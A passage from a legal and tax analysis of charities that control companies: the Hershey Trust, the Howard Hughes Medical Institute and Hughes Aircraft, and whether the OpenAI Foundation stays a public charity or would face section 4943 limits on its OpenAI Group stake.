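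The School may not have needed the money either. Its income already covered its costs, and it had no more students in 2005 than in 1963. Klick and Sitkoff agree that another $850 million would have made no difference to its daily work. They see this as a reason for courts to let such a rich trust pay for similar schools elsewhere. Without that change, the better argument for selling was that it would protect the School from a disaster at Hershey, a benefit the event study doesn't measure.

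The study gives strong evidence that investors valued Hershey more highly when they expected the Trust to sell. It can't show how much of the increase came from the prospect of ending the Trust's bad supervision and how much was an ordinary takeover premium. Klick and Sitkoff also warn against assuming that other charities lose as much.

### Hershey since the failed sale

The Trust's control of Hershey didn't protect every job. In 2007 the company announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico. Its chief executive resigned soon afterward, and the Trust replaced several directors. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, tried and failed to buy Hershey in 2016 and again in 2024.

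The attorney general is still one of the few parties that can supervise the Trust. In December 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the School's alumni association could not sue the trustees for breach of trust.

The Trust has reduced its stake slightly, partly by selling shares back to the company. The trustee's holdings fell from 31 percent of Hershey's equity in 2005 to about 28 percent in early 2026, while its share of the votes stayed at about 79 percent. According to Blarkad, the value of its Class B stock rose 14.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while its common stock rose only 7.6 percent in value. The trustee therefore probably sold some common shares, which carry one vote each, and kept its Class B shares, which carry ten.

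## Howard Hughes Medical Institute: keeping a company by not being a private foundation

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute owned all of Hughes Aircraft, one of the largest American makers of missiles, radar and satellites, from 1953 to 1985. It kept the company after 1969 by arguing that it was a medical research organization, a kind of public charity to which section 4943 would not apply. The Institute is probably the closest precedent for the OpenAI Foundation, because it was a nonprofit that controlled a major technology company and relied on its tax classification to keep it.

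### How the Institute got the company

Howard Hughes, the aviator and film producer, owned the Hughes Tool Company, an important supplier to the US Air Force. By 1953 he was refusing to make major decisions or let his executives make them, and his senior staff were threatening to resign together. According to Brinkley's *The Richest Foundation* (1986), the Air Force secretary threatened to cancel the company's contracts and gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problem. On the ninetieth day, Hughes created two Delaware corporations, Hughes Aircraft and the Institute. He moved part of Hughes Tool into Hughes Aircraft, gave all of Hughes Aircraft's stock to the Institute, and made himself the Institute's only trustee.

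This satisfied the Air Force and gave Hughes millions of dollars in tax deductions, but it did much less for medicine. The Institute started with an $18 million debt. For its first ten years, it had to pay most of the money it received from Hughes Aircraft to Hughes Tool, which Hughes still owned. In 1954, its first full year, it spent less than $45,000 on research. Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* puts its research support between 1953 and Hughes's death in 1976 at about $63 million, or less than $3 million a year. By 1976, Hughes Aircraft had annual sales of more than $1 billion.

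In 1955 the IRS refused to exempt the Institute from tax, calling it "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income." It reversed that decision in 1957, less than three months after Hughes made an interest-free loan of $205,000 to Vice President Richard Nixon's brother. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove the loan bought the ruling.

Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, began attacking the Institute in 1962. CAFE's *An Imposition on the Kindhearted American People* quotes his memo to a presidential panel, in which he argued that the Institute didn't qualify for exemption, mainly because it ran an unrelated business, Hughes Aircraft. Patman's long campaign against foundations helped bring about the 1969 Act, but the Institute claimed a status that put it outside most of the Act's rules.

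### What counts as a medical research organization

Under the IRS's *§ 1.170A–9* (2014), the charity's principal purpose must be medical research, which it must carry out continuously and directly, in conjunction with a hospital. The hospital has to be a charity or part of government. Research with a for-profit hospital doesn't count, according to the IRS's *Public Charity or Private Foundation Status*, a training text for the 2003 fiscal year.

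The charity must do the research itself. Grants to other organizations don't count, and a charity whose main purpose is making grants can't qualify. This helps to explain the Institute's unusual practice of putting scientists on its own payroll and placing them in university laboratories. The scientists were also members of the faculty, though some at Yale didn't have faculty identification cards.

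A charity can show that it is active enough by passing either of two tests:

- **Assets:** it devotes more than half of its assets to carrying out medical research.
- **Spending:** it spends at least 3.5 percent of the market value of its endowment on carrying out medical research.

The charity can use figures for the previous year or for the previous four years together. If its endowment were worth $1 billion in every year, it would need to spend $35 million in one year or $140 million over four. Laboratories and other property used for the research don't count as endowment.

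A charity that fails both tests can still qualify based on its circumstances, the most important being how far it fell short. In one of the IRS's examples, a charity that normally spends 3.5 percent receives a large bequest and spends only 3.1 percent that year. It keeps its status because it shows it will spend enough over the next four years.

Neither test limits how much of a company the charity may own. It could hold its entire endowment in one company and control every vote, as long as it spent enough on research.

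### The argument over the company's value

The Institute could hardly pass the asset test. UNLV Special Collections and Archives' *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* describes Hughes Aircraft as the Institute's only asset when it sold the company, and the company's missile manufacturing was not medical research. The Institute's status therefore depended on the spending test. The amount it had to spend depended on the value of Hughes Aircraft, which had no other shareholders and no market price.

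The $56 million the Institute spent in 1983 would have met the 3.5 percent requirement if Hughes Aircraft was worth no more than $1.6 billion. The company's net worth was about $1 billion, which would have required only $35 million of spending. But General Motors agreed to pay $5.2 billion for it in 1985, and 3.5 percent of that is $182 million. Hughes Aircraft may have been worth less in 1983, but the Institute would have passed only if the company was worth less than a third of the sale price.

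The Institute spent even less in earlier years. Brinkley's comparison of the 1986 budget with 1973 implies that it spent about $1.8 million in 1973, which would have been 3.5 percent of the company's value only if the company were worth about $51 million.

The IRS had long contended that the Institute did too little research to justify its status, and by 1986 it was auditing the years 1971 to 1984. They also disagreed about whether the laboratories at MIT and Caltech counted, because the laboratories had no connection with a hospital. The Institute's president, Donald Fredrickson, said in an interview with The Scientist (*Donald Fredrickson*), "We're not a private foundation and are not subject to private foundation rules." He also asked for a clearer definition of a medical research organization.

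### The court case over control

Under the Institute's charter, a trustee would manage and control it, and Hughes would name his successor or decide how to choose one. He died in April 1976 without doing either. Whoever controlled the Institute would also control a company that had 64,300 employees by 1982.

In 1978 the attorney general of Delaware and an administrator of Hughes's estate asked a Delaware court to name a new trustee. Shortly afterward, the Institute's executive committee abolished the position of trustee, relying on a sentence in the bylaws that gave the committee the trustee's powers if there was no trustee. The attorney general challenged the abolition, arguing that Hughes had never approved the sentence.

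In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), Chancellor Brown agreed with the attorney general. Hughes had signed a resolution adopting the bylaws on March 18, 1971, but his lawyer didn't propose the sentence until April 5. Hughes communicated almost entirely through a small group of aides, and nobody could remember hearing that he had approved the addition. He had also been furious about a similar provision that the committee adopted in 1968 without telling him. Brown held that the committee was only a caretaker, so the court would have to appoint trustees.

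The attorney general and the Institute each chose four of the new trustees, and those eight chose a ninth. According to the Institute (HHMI), the court appointed the original eight for life. The new board first met in May 1984. It included the president of the University of Chicago, a former chairman of the chemical company DuPont, a relative of Hughes and one of his longtime employees.

### The sale and the tax settlement

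In January 1985 the trustees decided that their legal duty to invest prudently required them to diversify. In June they chose General Motors' bid over those of Ford and Boeing. The Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985) reports a price of $2.7 billion in cash and about $2.5 billion in a new class of GM stock. The stock's value depended partly on Hughes Aircraft's profits, so nearly half of the Institute's proceeds were still tied to the company at first. GM guaranteed the value of the shares for three years.

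The sale closed on December 20, 1985, and gave the Institute a larger endowment than the Ford Foundation's. It also gave the IRS a market price for Hughes Aircraft, which made the tax dispute easier to settle. Under the 1987 settlement, the Institute paid the government $35 million and agreed to spend another $500 million over ten years, on top of the usual 3.5 percent.

At the sale price, the 3.5 percent requirement came to $182 million a year, and the settlement added an average of $50 million a year. Together they came to $232 million, close to the Institute's 1988 operating budget of $230 million. The Institute kept its status as a medical research organization and could start a large program of grants for science education.

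These terms look fairly lenient. The Institute had spent very little for most of its history, and the government received less than 1 percent of the sale price. But most of the settlement went to charitable work, and a huge penalty would have taken money from medical research to punish decisions made largely under Hughes.

### What ended the Institute's ownership

The Los Angeles Times reported that the IRS's case would eventually have forced a sale even if the trustees had not decided to diversify. Brinkley goes further, writing that IRS pressure left the Institute little choice.

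Even if the IRS had won and treated the Institute as a private foundation from the start, section 4943 itself would not have forced an immediate sale. Because the Institute had owned all of Hughes Aircraft in May 1969, the rules for older holdings would ordinarily have let it keep the whole company until May 1989, and up to half of it for another 15 years.

The annual spending requirements were more urgent. At the usual 5 percent, a private foundation worth $5.2 billion would have had to pay out about $260 million a year, and Hughes Aircraft earned only $266 million in 1984. Even the 3.5 percent required of a medical research organization would have taken about two-thirds of the company's profit. The Institute could perhaps have borrowed money or sold some of its shares, but it couldn't easily keep the whole company and leave most of the profits in it.

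The court's decision probably determined when the sale happened. The old executive committee had generally accepted the judgment of Hughes Aircraft's managers, who wanted the company to stay independent. The new trustees decided to sell within a year of their first meeting. Their duty to invest prudently gave them a legal reason to sell, and the tax dispute made waiting expensive.

The price seems to have mattered less to the decision to sell, because the trustees had decided to diversify five months before they accepted GM's offer. GM paid nearly 20 times Hughes Aircraft's annual profit, while many similar companies were worth 10 to 15 times theirs. The high price explains why the trustees chose GM, though they might have reconsidered selling if every bid had been poor.

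### How Congress narrowed the exemption in 2006

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 applied section 4943 to two groups that had been exempt because they were public charities or parts of public charities. It did not apply section 4944 to either group, and it applied neither section to medical research organizations.

A public charity legally owns the money in a donor-advised fund, but it usually follows the donor's recommendations. Section 4943 now treats the fund as a private foundation and counts the shares held by its donors, advisers and their families together with the fund's own.

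Suppose a woman owns 60 percent of a company and gives a 10 percent stake to her donor-advised fund. She still owns 50 percent, so the fund's permitted holding is zero and it generally has five years to sell. If she gave the same shares to a university's general endowment, section 4943 would not limit how long the university could keep them.

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 8940* list separate tests for the different kinds of ties a supporting organization can have to the charity it serves. Whether section 4943 applies depends mainly on how close the tie is.

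| Type | Tie to the supported charity | Does section 4943 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | The supported charity controls it, usually by appointing most of its board | No |
| Type II | The same people control both charities | Only if it accepts a gift from someone who controls the supported charity, or from that person's family or companies |
| Type III, functionally integrated | A looser tie, but it carries out the supported charity's work or otherwise plays a direct part in it | No |
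| Type III, not functionally integrated | A looser tie, and it mainly gives the supported charity money | Yes |

The last type looks most like a private foundation. A founder can give such an organization a company, strongly influence its board and have it send some of the income to a hospital that cannot replace the directors. The hospital must have some say in how the organization operates, but it may be reluctant to criticize a donor whose money it needs. The organization generally has to distribute at least 3.5 percent of the value of its investment assets each year.

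Type I organizations are different because the hospital can replace their directors. A functionally integrated type III organization might run the hospital's research laboratory, so the hospital can see its work more directly.

The rule for type II addresses a donor who controls both charities. If the same family runs a small public charity and the organization that supports it, the charity can't supervise the family independently. Types I and III face a harsher rule. If they accept a gift from someone who controls the supported charity, they stop being supporting organizations, and they then become private foundations unless they fit another category.

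The IRS can exempt particular holdings of a supporting organization if they are consistent with its charitable purpose. The 2006 law also contains the clause on community holdings that might protect Hershey. Despite these exceptions, a type III organization that mainly makes grants can no longer assume that it may keep a founder's company.

### Should public charities be exempt?

An IRS publication reproduced by Tax Notes describes public charities as generally having broad public support or actively supporting charities that do. The main argument for exempting them from the limits on owning companies is that other people already watch them. Donors who dislike how a charity manages a company can give elsewhere, and the public support test tries to measure how much a charity relies on such donors.

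An active program can also bring scrutiny. A hospital has patients, doctors and state inspectors, and a school has parents and teachers. Many of them would notice if the charity cut services while a company it owned kept all its profits. A charity with salaries to pay also has a stronger reason to demand dividends than a family foundation whose directors mainly want to keep control of a business.

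A strict limit could also hinder universities and hospitals that start companies to develop their own research. If section 4943 applied to these institutions, they might have to give up control of a company before it had found other investors, unless it counted as a functionally related business.

These arguments are convincing for a university that owns a few small companies, but much weaker for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which had one major donor, one trustee and one company. Its medical advisers chose researchers but had no control over Hughes Aircraft, and they never heard from Hughes after the mid-1950s. Apart from the founding, the institute's minute book for 1953 to 1968 recorded only one minor resolution, in 1955. Most of the effective scrutiny came from Patman, the IRS and the attorney general.

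The IRS's failure to enforce the spending test is a partial defense of the exemption, since a realistic valuation in the early 1970s would have forced the Institute to spend far more or lose its status. But the IRS took until 1987 to settle tax years going back to 1971, and a fixed ownership limit avoids such long investigations.

Keeping Hughes Aircraft for so long also made the Institute very rich. If it had sold the company in the 1950s, it might never have had $5.2 billion to spend on medicine. But this depended on Hughes Aircraft being unusually successful, and the Institute would have had almost nothing if the company had failed. Researchers received little of the value while Hughes was alive.

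The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for a charity with substantial outside funding or a large program that doesn't depend on a single company. The 2006 law has no test for either. A new medical research organization could still own all of a missile manufacturer if it spent 3.5 percent of the company's value on research each year.

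## Why the OpenAI Foundation counts as a public charity

Unlike the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which avoided section 4943 because of what it did, the OpenAI Foundation avoids it because of where its money comes from. On Schedule A, it claims to be a charity that gets a substantial part of its support from government or the general public. The test for that category compares gifts with investment income over five years and does not count the value of what the charity owns, so even a charity with more than $100 billion of stock can pass with a few million dollars of donations. The Foundation passed easily on its 2024 figures, but it could fail within a few years, depending partly on how it takes money out of OpenAI Group.

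### What the Foundation owns and gives away

OpenAI recapitalized in October 2025, changing the kinds of stock and other claims through which people own the business. The nonprofit and the company also took their present names. They have the same mission, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation's 26 percent stake was then worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

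EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that the stake was worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and that the Foundation's rights to further shares were worth another $26.8 billion. OpenAI's valuation has risen a great deal since 2025. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a November 2026 deal that would make even a 20 percent stake worth $250 billion.

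The Foundation's stake has probably fallen below 26 percent. An $11 billion investment at a $1.25 trillion valuation buys about 0.9 percent of the company, which alone would reduce a 26 percent stake to 25.8 percent. Any other shares OpenAI Group issued after October 2025 would have reduced it further, so the current stake may be a few points below 26 percent.

At the end of 2024, the nonprofit reported total assets of only $14.7 million, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The return mentions the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI's operating companies, but the balance sheet lists no investments. The holdings reported a year later were more than 11,000 times the 2024 total. Much of that increase must come from how the Foundation now holds and records its interest, since it already controlled the business.

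Its grants have also grown, though far less, from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 money went to 208 American nonprofits for work such as training young people in technology and supporting veterans' mental health. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board had recommended that OpenAI significantly increase the nonprofit's resources. The 2025 grants still equaled only about 0.025 percent of the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of that year.

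The Foundation plans to give much more. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported another $9.5 million in community grants in June 2026 and plans for $50 million more later in the year. Board chair Bret Taylor has talked of $1 billion for 2026 across medical research, the economic effects of AI, protection against its risks, and community programs. The law doesn't require this spending. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* points out that the 5 percent annual payout rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because, despite its name, it is a public charity.

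### How the public support test works

The calculation on Schedule A covers the current tax year and the four before it. The charity works through these steps:

1. Add up all gifts, grants and membership fees, leaving out any "unusual grants." A charity that receives tax revenue or free government services adds those as well.
2. Add dividends, interest, rents, royalties, net income from unrelated businesses and other income, but not gains from selling capital assets such as shares. The result is total support.
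3. Work out 2 percent of total support. This is the most that any one donor's gifts can contribute to public support.
4. Subtract the part of each donor's gifts that is above the cap from the gifts in step 1. The result is public support.
5. Divide public support by total support.

*Public support percentage = (gifts − amounts above the cap) ÷ (gifts + investment and other income)*

Suppose a charity has $10 million of total support, including $3 million from one donor. The cap is $200,000, so the donor adds $3 million to total support but only $200,000 to public support. The cap does not apply to gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities.

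The charity passes automatically if public support makes up **one third or more** of its total support. It therefore needs at least one dollar of public support for every two dollars of other support.

A charity whose public support is **between 10 percent and one third** of its total support can still pass if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported. The Treasury's regulation requires it to be organized and run so as to keep attracting money from the public or government. The IRS also considers, among other things, whether many people give, whether the board represents the public and whether the public uses the charity's services.

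**Below 10 percent.** The charity fails for that period.

A charity that receives one very large gift can leave it out of the calculation completely if it qualifies as an "unusual grant." The gift must be unexpectedly large, and counting it must endanger the charity's status. The donor must also be disinterested, and the charity's public support must be part of what attracted the gift.

A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status for the next year, whatever that year's figures are. A single bad year therefore can't turn it into a private foundation, and the charity has time to find new donors.

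### The 2024 calculation

The Foundation reported the following amounts for 2020 to 2024.

| Year | Gifts | Investment income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| **Total** | **$7,693,730** | **$1,175,096** |

It reported no gifts above the cap, so all $7,693,730 counted as public support:

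*$7,693,730 ÷ ($7,693,730 + $1,175,096) = $7,693,730 ÷ $8,868,826 = 86.75 percent*

That is far above one third, but it depends almost entirely on gifts from 2020 and 2023. In 2024 the Foundation received very little in donations, and investment income made up 99.4 percent of its revenue. The public support percentage was 98.78 percent the previous year, and it fell mainly because $33.6 million of gifts from 2019 dropped out of the five-year period.

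The Foundation could have received another $14.2 million of investment income before its public support percentage fell below one third, and another $68.1 million before it fell below 10 percent. Those sums are large relative to its 2024 balance sheet but tiny relative to its assets a year later, when a dividend of 0.01 percent on its $140.2 billion stake would have been about $14 million.

The calculation seems to leave out rent. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a database page with figures from the nonprofit's returns, lists $515,000 of rental income for 2020. Filers are supposed to report rents on Schedule A, but the Foundation's figure for that year doesn't include them. There may be a technical reason, and adding the rent would only lower the result to 82.0 percent.

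It matters much more who made the gifts. The cap was $177,377, so the $5.0 million from 2023 must have come from at least 29 donors, or at least partly from donors that the cap doesn't cover. A wealthy person can generally avoid the cap by giving through a donor-advised fund, because the public charity that runs the fund is legally the donor. If one person had instead given the whole $5.0 million directly, only $177,377 of it would have counted:

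*($2,670,571 from other years + $177,377) ÷ $8,868,826 = 32.1 percent*

The Foundation would then have been just below one third. Outsiders can't check this part of the calculation, because public charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly, but there is no particular reason to think the Foundation's figures are wrong.

### Dividends, share sales and gifts from OpenAI Group

Suppose the Foundation had needed $1 billion for grants in 2024. Its public support percentage would have depended on how it got the money:

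- **Dividend:** the whole $1 billion is investment income, and the percentage falls to 0.8.
- **Gift from OpenAI Group:** the whole $1 billion counts toward total support, but the cap limits its contribution to public support to about $20 million. The percentage falls to 2.8.
- **Sale of shares:** the gain doesn't count at all, and the percentage stays at 86.75.

The Foundation probably couldn't treat a gift from OpenAI Group as an unusual grant. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so the company is hardly a disinterested donor.

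Leaving out capital gains makes some sense. The test is supposed to identify a charity's regular supporters, and a charity with thousands of small donors shouldn't lose its status because it sold a valuable building. But a charity that sells $1 billion of stock every year doesn't depend on the public any more than one that collects $1 billion of dividends. For a charity with one enormous shareholding, the rule makes its tax status depend partly on whether its board chooses to sell stock or rely on dividends.

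If OpenAI Group bought the shares back, the Foundation would need careful advice, because federal tax law treats some buybacks as dividends, especially if the shareholder owns about the same percentage of the company afterward. A sale to outside investors avoids dividend treatment.

Although the proceeds from selling shares are left out of the calculation, interest earned on them counts. At 4 percent, $1 billion in cash earns $40 million a year. The Foundation could therefore fail the test without ever receiving a dividend if it sold shares well before it needed the money.

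### The years after 2024

The 2025 calculation covers 2021 to 2025, so the 2020 gifts no longer count. In the first four of those years, gifts made up $5,032,269 of the $6,110,732 in total support, or 82.4 percent. If the Foundation received no gifts in 2025, it could have about $9.0 million of investment income that year before gifts fell below one third of total support, and $44.2 million before they fell below 10 percent.

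The Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, and it started the year with only $14.1 million in cash. Unless it left some of the grants unpaid until 2026, it needed at least $27 million in new money. The table shows what its percentage would be if it raised that amount from one source and had no other income in 2025.

| Source of the $27 million | Public support percentage |
|---|---|
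| Sale of shares | 82.4% |
| Dividend from OpenAI Group | 15.2% |
| Gift from OpenAI Group | 17.2% |
| Gifts of $27,000 each from 1,000 people | 96.7% |

The Foundation would remain a public charity for 2025 even with the dividend or the company gift, because its 2024 result carries over. It could first lose that status under this test in 2026, and only if it fails on both the 2025 and 2026 figures.

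This could happen fairly easily. If the Foundation received no significant gifts in either year, it would fall below one third in the 2026 calculation once its investment income for the two years exceeded about $9.0 million. At 4 percent interest, $225 million of cash would earn that in a year. A foundation that wants to give away $1 billion a year might well keep that much cash in the bank.

The Foundation could then try the facts-and-circumstances test, but in 2024 it received $4,433 in gifts and spent nothing on fundraising, which does little to show that it was trying to attract public support. It could argue that the public benefits from OpenAI's free products, though the company, not the Foundation, provides them. It would also have to keep its public support above 10 percent of its total support.

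The Foundation will eventually need new donors even if it keeps its investment income low. The 2023 gifts count for the last time in the 2027 calculation, whose result also applies to 2028. From 2029 the Foundation can pass the one-third test only with gifts it received in 2024 or later.

Finding enough donors would not be very hard. Suppose the Foundation earned $40 million of interest a year, or $200 million over five years. It would need $100 million of public support, and the cap would be about $6 million per donor. Seventeen unrelated people who each gave $6 million over the five years would be enough to satisfy the test of support from the general public.

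### The argument that it is already a private foundation

After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar in residence at UCLA Law, argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it is still a public charity, and she also considers what reclassification would mean for it. The 2024 calculation supports her conclusion, and the carry-over makes it hard to dispute for 2025 unless the figures are wrong.

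A charity's status under the tax code doesn't depend on its name, so the OpenAI Foundation's new name doesn't affect whether it is a public charity. Community foundations, for example, are usually public charities. Making grants doesn't turn a public charity into a private foundation either, although a grantmaker with one huge asset looks a lot like a private foundation.

The recapitalization is a better reason for doubt. The Foundation received stock worth about $130 billion, and if even a small part of this was a gift from one donor, it would far exceed the few million dollars of public support. A $1 billion gift would reduce the 2025 public support percentage to about 2.5%, and the Foundation would have to argue that the gift was an unusual grant.

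But the nonprofit already controlled OpenAI's business and held an interest in it before October 2025, so the natural reading is that it exchanged an old interest for a new one. An exchange is not a donation, and any gain on it would ordinarily be a capital gain, which the test excludes. The IRS could still question whether everything the Foundation received, including the rights to further shares, was in return for something it already had. That challenge seems considerably weaker than Aprill's argument, since critics of the recapitalization usually complain that the nonprofit received too little.

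The title of Aprill's paper also asks whether the Foundation should be a private foundation. The policy case for reclassifying it is stronger than the legal one. Public charities are exempt from section 4943 mainly because they face outside scrutiny, but donors who gave $4,433 in a year can't put much pressure on a charity with holdings of $167 billion. Private foundation status would increase the Foundation's spending by imposing the annual payout, but it could also weaken its control of OpenAI Group by forcing it to give up much of its voting power. Someone who wants the Foundation to restrain OpenAI could therefore reasonably prefer to leave its status alone.

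### What could change the Foundation's status

A public offering of OpenAI's shares would make it easier for the Foundation to pass. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public, but it has not set a date. Once the shares are listed, the Foundation could sell them in small amounts as it needs money, so it would hold little cash and earn little interest. Dividends from OpenAI Group would be a problem, but the company is unlikely to pay them soon because it is still raising billions of dollars from investors.

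Gifts from OpenAI's founders could cause trouble earlier. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to give large amounts of stock to charity after their companies go public. If an OpenAI founder gave $1 billion of that stock to the Foundation, the cap would exclude nearly all of the gift from public support, as it would for a gift from OpenAI Group. The Foundation might treat the gift as an unusual grant if the founder had no role there. This would be much harder if the donor were Sam Altman, who was a director of the nonprofit when he signed its 2024 return. A founder who wanted to protect the Foundation's status would do better to give the stock to another charity.

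If the Foundation failed the support test, it could try to qualify under another category on Schedule A, but none fits well. Box 10 limits investment income to one third of total support, so large dividends or interest payments would rule that out too. To qualify as a supporting organization, the Foundation would have to serve another public charity, which in the safest version would appoint most of the Foundation's board. The Foundation could hardly qualify as a medical research organization, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, because medical research is not the Foundation's principal purpose.

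Congress could also change the rules. Some members have objected that people who give appreciated stock to charity can deduct its full market value without ever paying tax on the gain. UCLA Law describes this objection as part of a growing debate about how to oversee tax-exempt organizations. A law that dealt only with donors' tax breaks would not change the Foundation's status. But Congress extended section 4943 in 2006 and could do so again, this time to public charities that hold most of their wealth in one company. The public support test would then no longer protect the Foundation's stake.

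## Would the OpenAI Foundation have to sell, and which shares?

As long as the OpenAI Foundation remains a public charity, sections 4943 and 4944 don't apply to it, and federal tax law doesn't require it to sell any of its stake in OpenAI Group. State law, however, requires the Foundation to diversify unless it has a good reason not to.

If the Foundation became a private foundation, it would probably lose control of OpenAI Group under section 4943 but keep most or all of its money, because it appoints the board through its Class N stock. That stock is separate from its common stock, which was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025.

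### The state duty to diversify

The Foundation is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and it isn't settled which state's law governs its investments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out the state's conditions for not opposing the recapitalization, refers to the directors' duties under Delaware law but also notes that the Foundation holds charitable assets in California. The choice makes little difference because both states impose the duty to diversify in the same words. The Foundation could argue that Delaware's statute on the duty covers only trusts and estates, but its directors would still owe the Foundation an ordinary duty of care.

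Program-related assets are exempt from the duty to diversify. The Class N stock almost certainly qualifies, because the Foundation holds it to choose the company's directors, not to earn a return. The duty probably covers the common stock, though this is less clear. OpenAI's lawyers told California in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity, which had "always been dedicated to charitable purposes." That doesn't distinguish the stock from an ordinary investment, because a charity dedicates its whole endowment to charitable purposes, including any index funds. They also promoted the recapitalization as a way to give the nonprofit quicker access to capital, which sounds like a reason for holding an investment.

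The Foundation could still keep it by pointing to special circumstances. Its best argument is that the common stock helps to protect its control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can remove directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote. While the Foundation owns 26 percent, the other shareholders own 74 percent, and about 90 percent of their shares would have to vote for removal:

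*66.7 ÷ 74 = 90 percent*

If the Foundation sold all its common stock, two-thirds of the shares would be enough, and the Foundation would have no vote. This is a good reason to keep a large block of shares, but not every share, since selling a tenth of the stake would weaken the protection only slightly.

The Foundation could also argue that it should wait until OpenAI goes public, because it might well get a better price then. That argument justifies delaying a sale, but not keeping the shares permanently.

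The case for selling some shares soon is that the Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society resilient to AI, and it couldn't keep that commitment if OpenAI failed. If OpenAI's shares lost 90 percent of their value, the Foundation's common stock would be worth about $14 billion. It could raise the $25 billion by selling about 18 percent of its shares at the end-of-2025 price.

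A prudent board would probably sell some shares once there was a reasonable market for them, but a court is unlikely to order it to, because the board needs only reasonable grounds for its decision. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also agreed not to oppose a recapitalization that left nearly all of the charity's wealth in one company, so they would find it awkward to call the same concentration obviously imprudent a year later. The agreement with California does not prevent a sale either. It requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a weakening of its Class N rights, but not before selling common stock.

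### If votes followed the 26 percent stake

Now suppose the Foundation became a private foundation. The simplest calculation under section 4943 treats each common share as having one vote for directors, and assumes that no insider owns any:

- **Excess:** 26 percent − 20 percent = 6 percent of the company
- **Value of the excess:** (6 ÷ 26) × $140.2 billion = $32.4 billion
- **Initial tax:** 10 percent × $32.4 billion = $3.2 billion a year
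- **Additional tax:** 200 percent × $32.4 billion = $64.7 billion

These are minimum figures. If insiders owned 3 percent of OpenAI Group, the excess would be 9 percent of the company, or $48.5 billion.

Microsoft's stake could make the result far worse. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI Group after the recapitalization, so if it were an insider, the Foundation's permitted holding would be zero. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that Microsoft had never funded the nonprofit directly and had no seat on its board, which suggests that it isn't an insider now. But it would become one if OpenAI Group gave the Foundation enough money to be a substantial contributor, because anyone who owns more than 20 percent of a company that is a substantial contributor is also an insider. A gift of $27 million, roughly what the Foundation needed for its 2025 grants, would very probably be enough. The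 Foundation's whole $140.2 billion holding would then be excess, and the additional tax would be about $280 billion.

The figures also change when OpenAI Group issues new shares. According to Jones's *Enterprise Foundations*, the company aims to raise $60 billion or more in its public offering. If it raised $60 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, a 26 percent stake would fall to 24.8 percent. The excess would fall to 4.8 percent of the company but be worth about $63 billion at the new valuation.

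### If Class N stock carries the votes

The IRS would probably use a different calculation from the one above, because its regulation normally measures voting stock by the power to elect directors, and only the Foundation has that power at OpenAI Group. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, lists the Foundation's "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's board among the Delaware attorney general's conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) describes the same power, so the arrangement was still in place almost a year later.

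The Foundation holds this power through what Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, call a special share of Class N stock. There may be only one such share, which would explain why the company's charter authorizes 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock, as Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports.

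If Class N stock alone elects the board, the Foundation has 100 percent of the votes and is 80 percentage points over the limit. Selling common stock would not reduce that excess, even if the Foundation sold all $140.2 billion of it.

Two of the charter's terms complicate this reading, and the first concerns Class B common stock. According to the agreement with California, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to create or issue stock that can vote on the election of directors, or to give existing shares that right. This suggests that ordinary shares don't have that right. But the clause exempts Class B stock issued in an acquisition, and the exemption would have little purpose if Class B stock could never vote for directors. If it can, the Foundation's percentage might be lower than 100, but it would still be far above 20 as long as the Foundation alone can appoint directors.

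The other complication is that the other shareholders can remove directors, though the charter limits them to a third of the board in any 12 months. With seven directors, the number implied by OpenAI's published list, they could remove two a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The IRS might give this power some weight, since elections are only "normally" the test under the regulation. But a shareholder who can remove a director without choosing the next one has much less influence than the shareholder who chooses all of them, so the Foundation would very likely remain far over the limit.

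### What the Foundation would have to give up

A foundation that owns all of a large class of stock can sell four-fifths of it, but the OpenAI Foundation can't sell four-fifths of a single share. It would have to transfer the share, cancel it or change the rights it carries. What happens to the common stock depends on who elects the board afterward. The table assumes that the Foundation's insiders own no voting stock.

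| Who chooses the board | Foundation's votes | What the Foundation must sell |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated organization that takes over the Class N share | 0% | No common stock |
| All common shareholders, including the Foundation | 26% | $32.4 billion of common stock |
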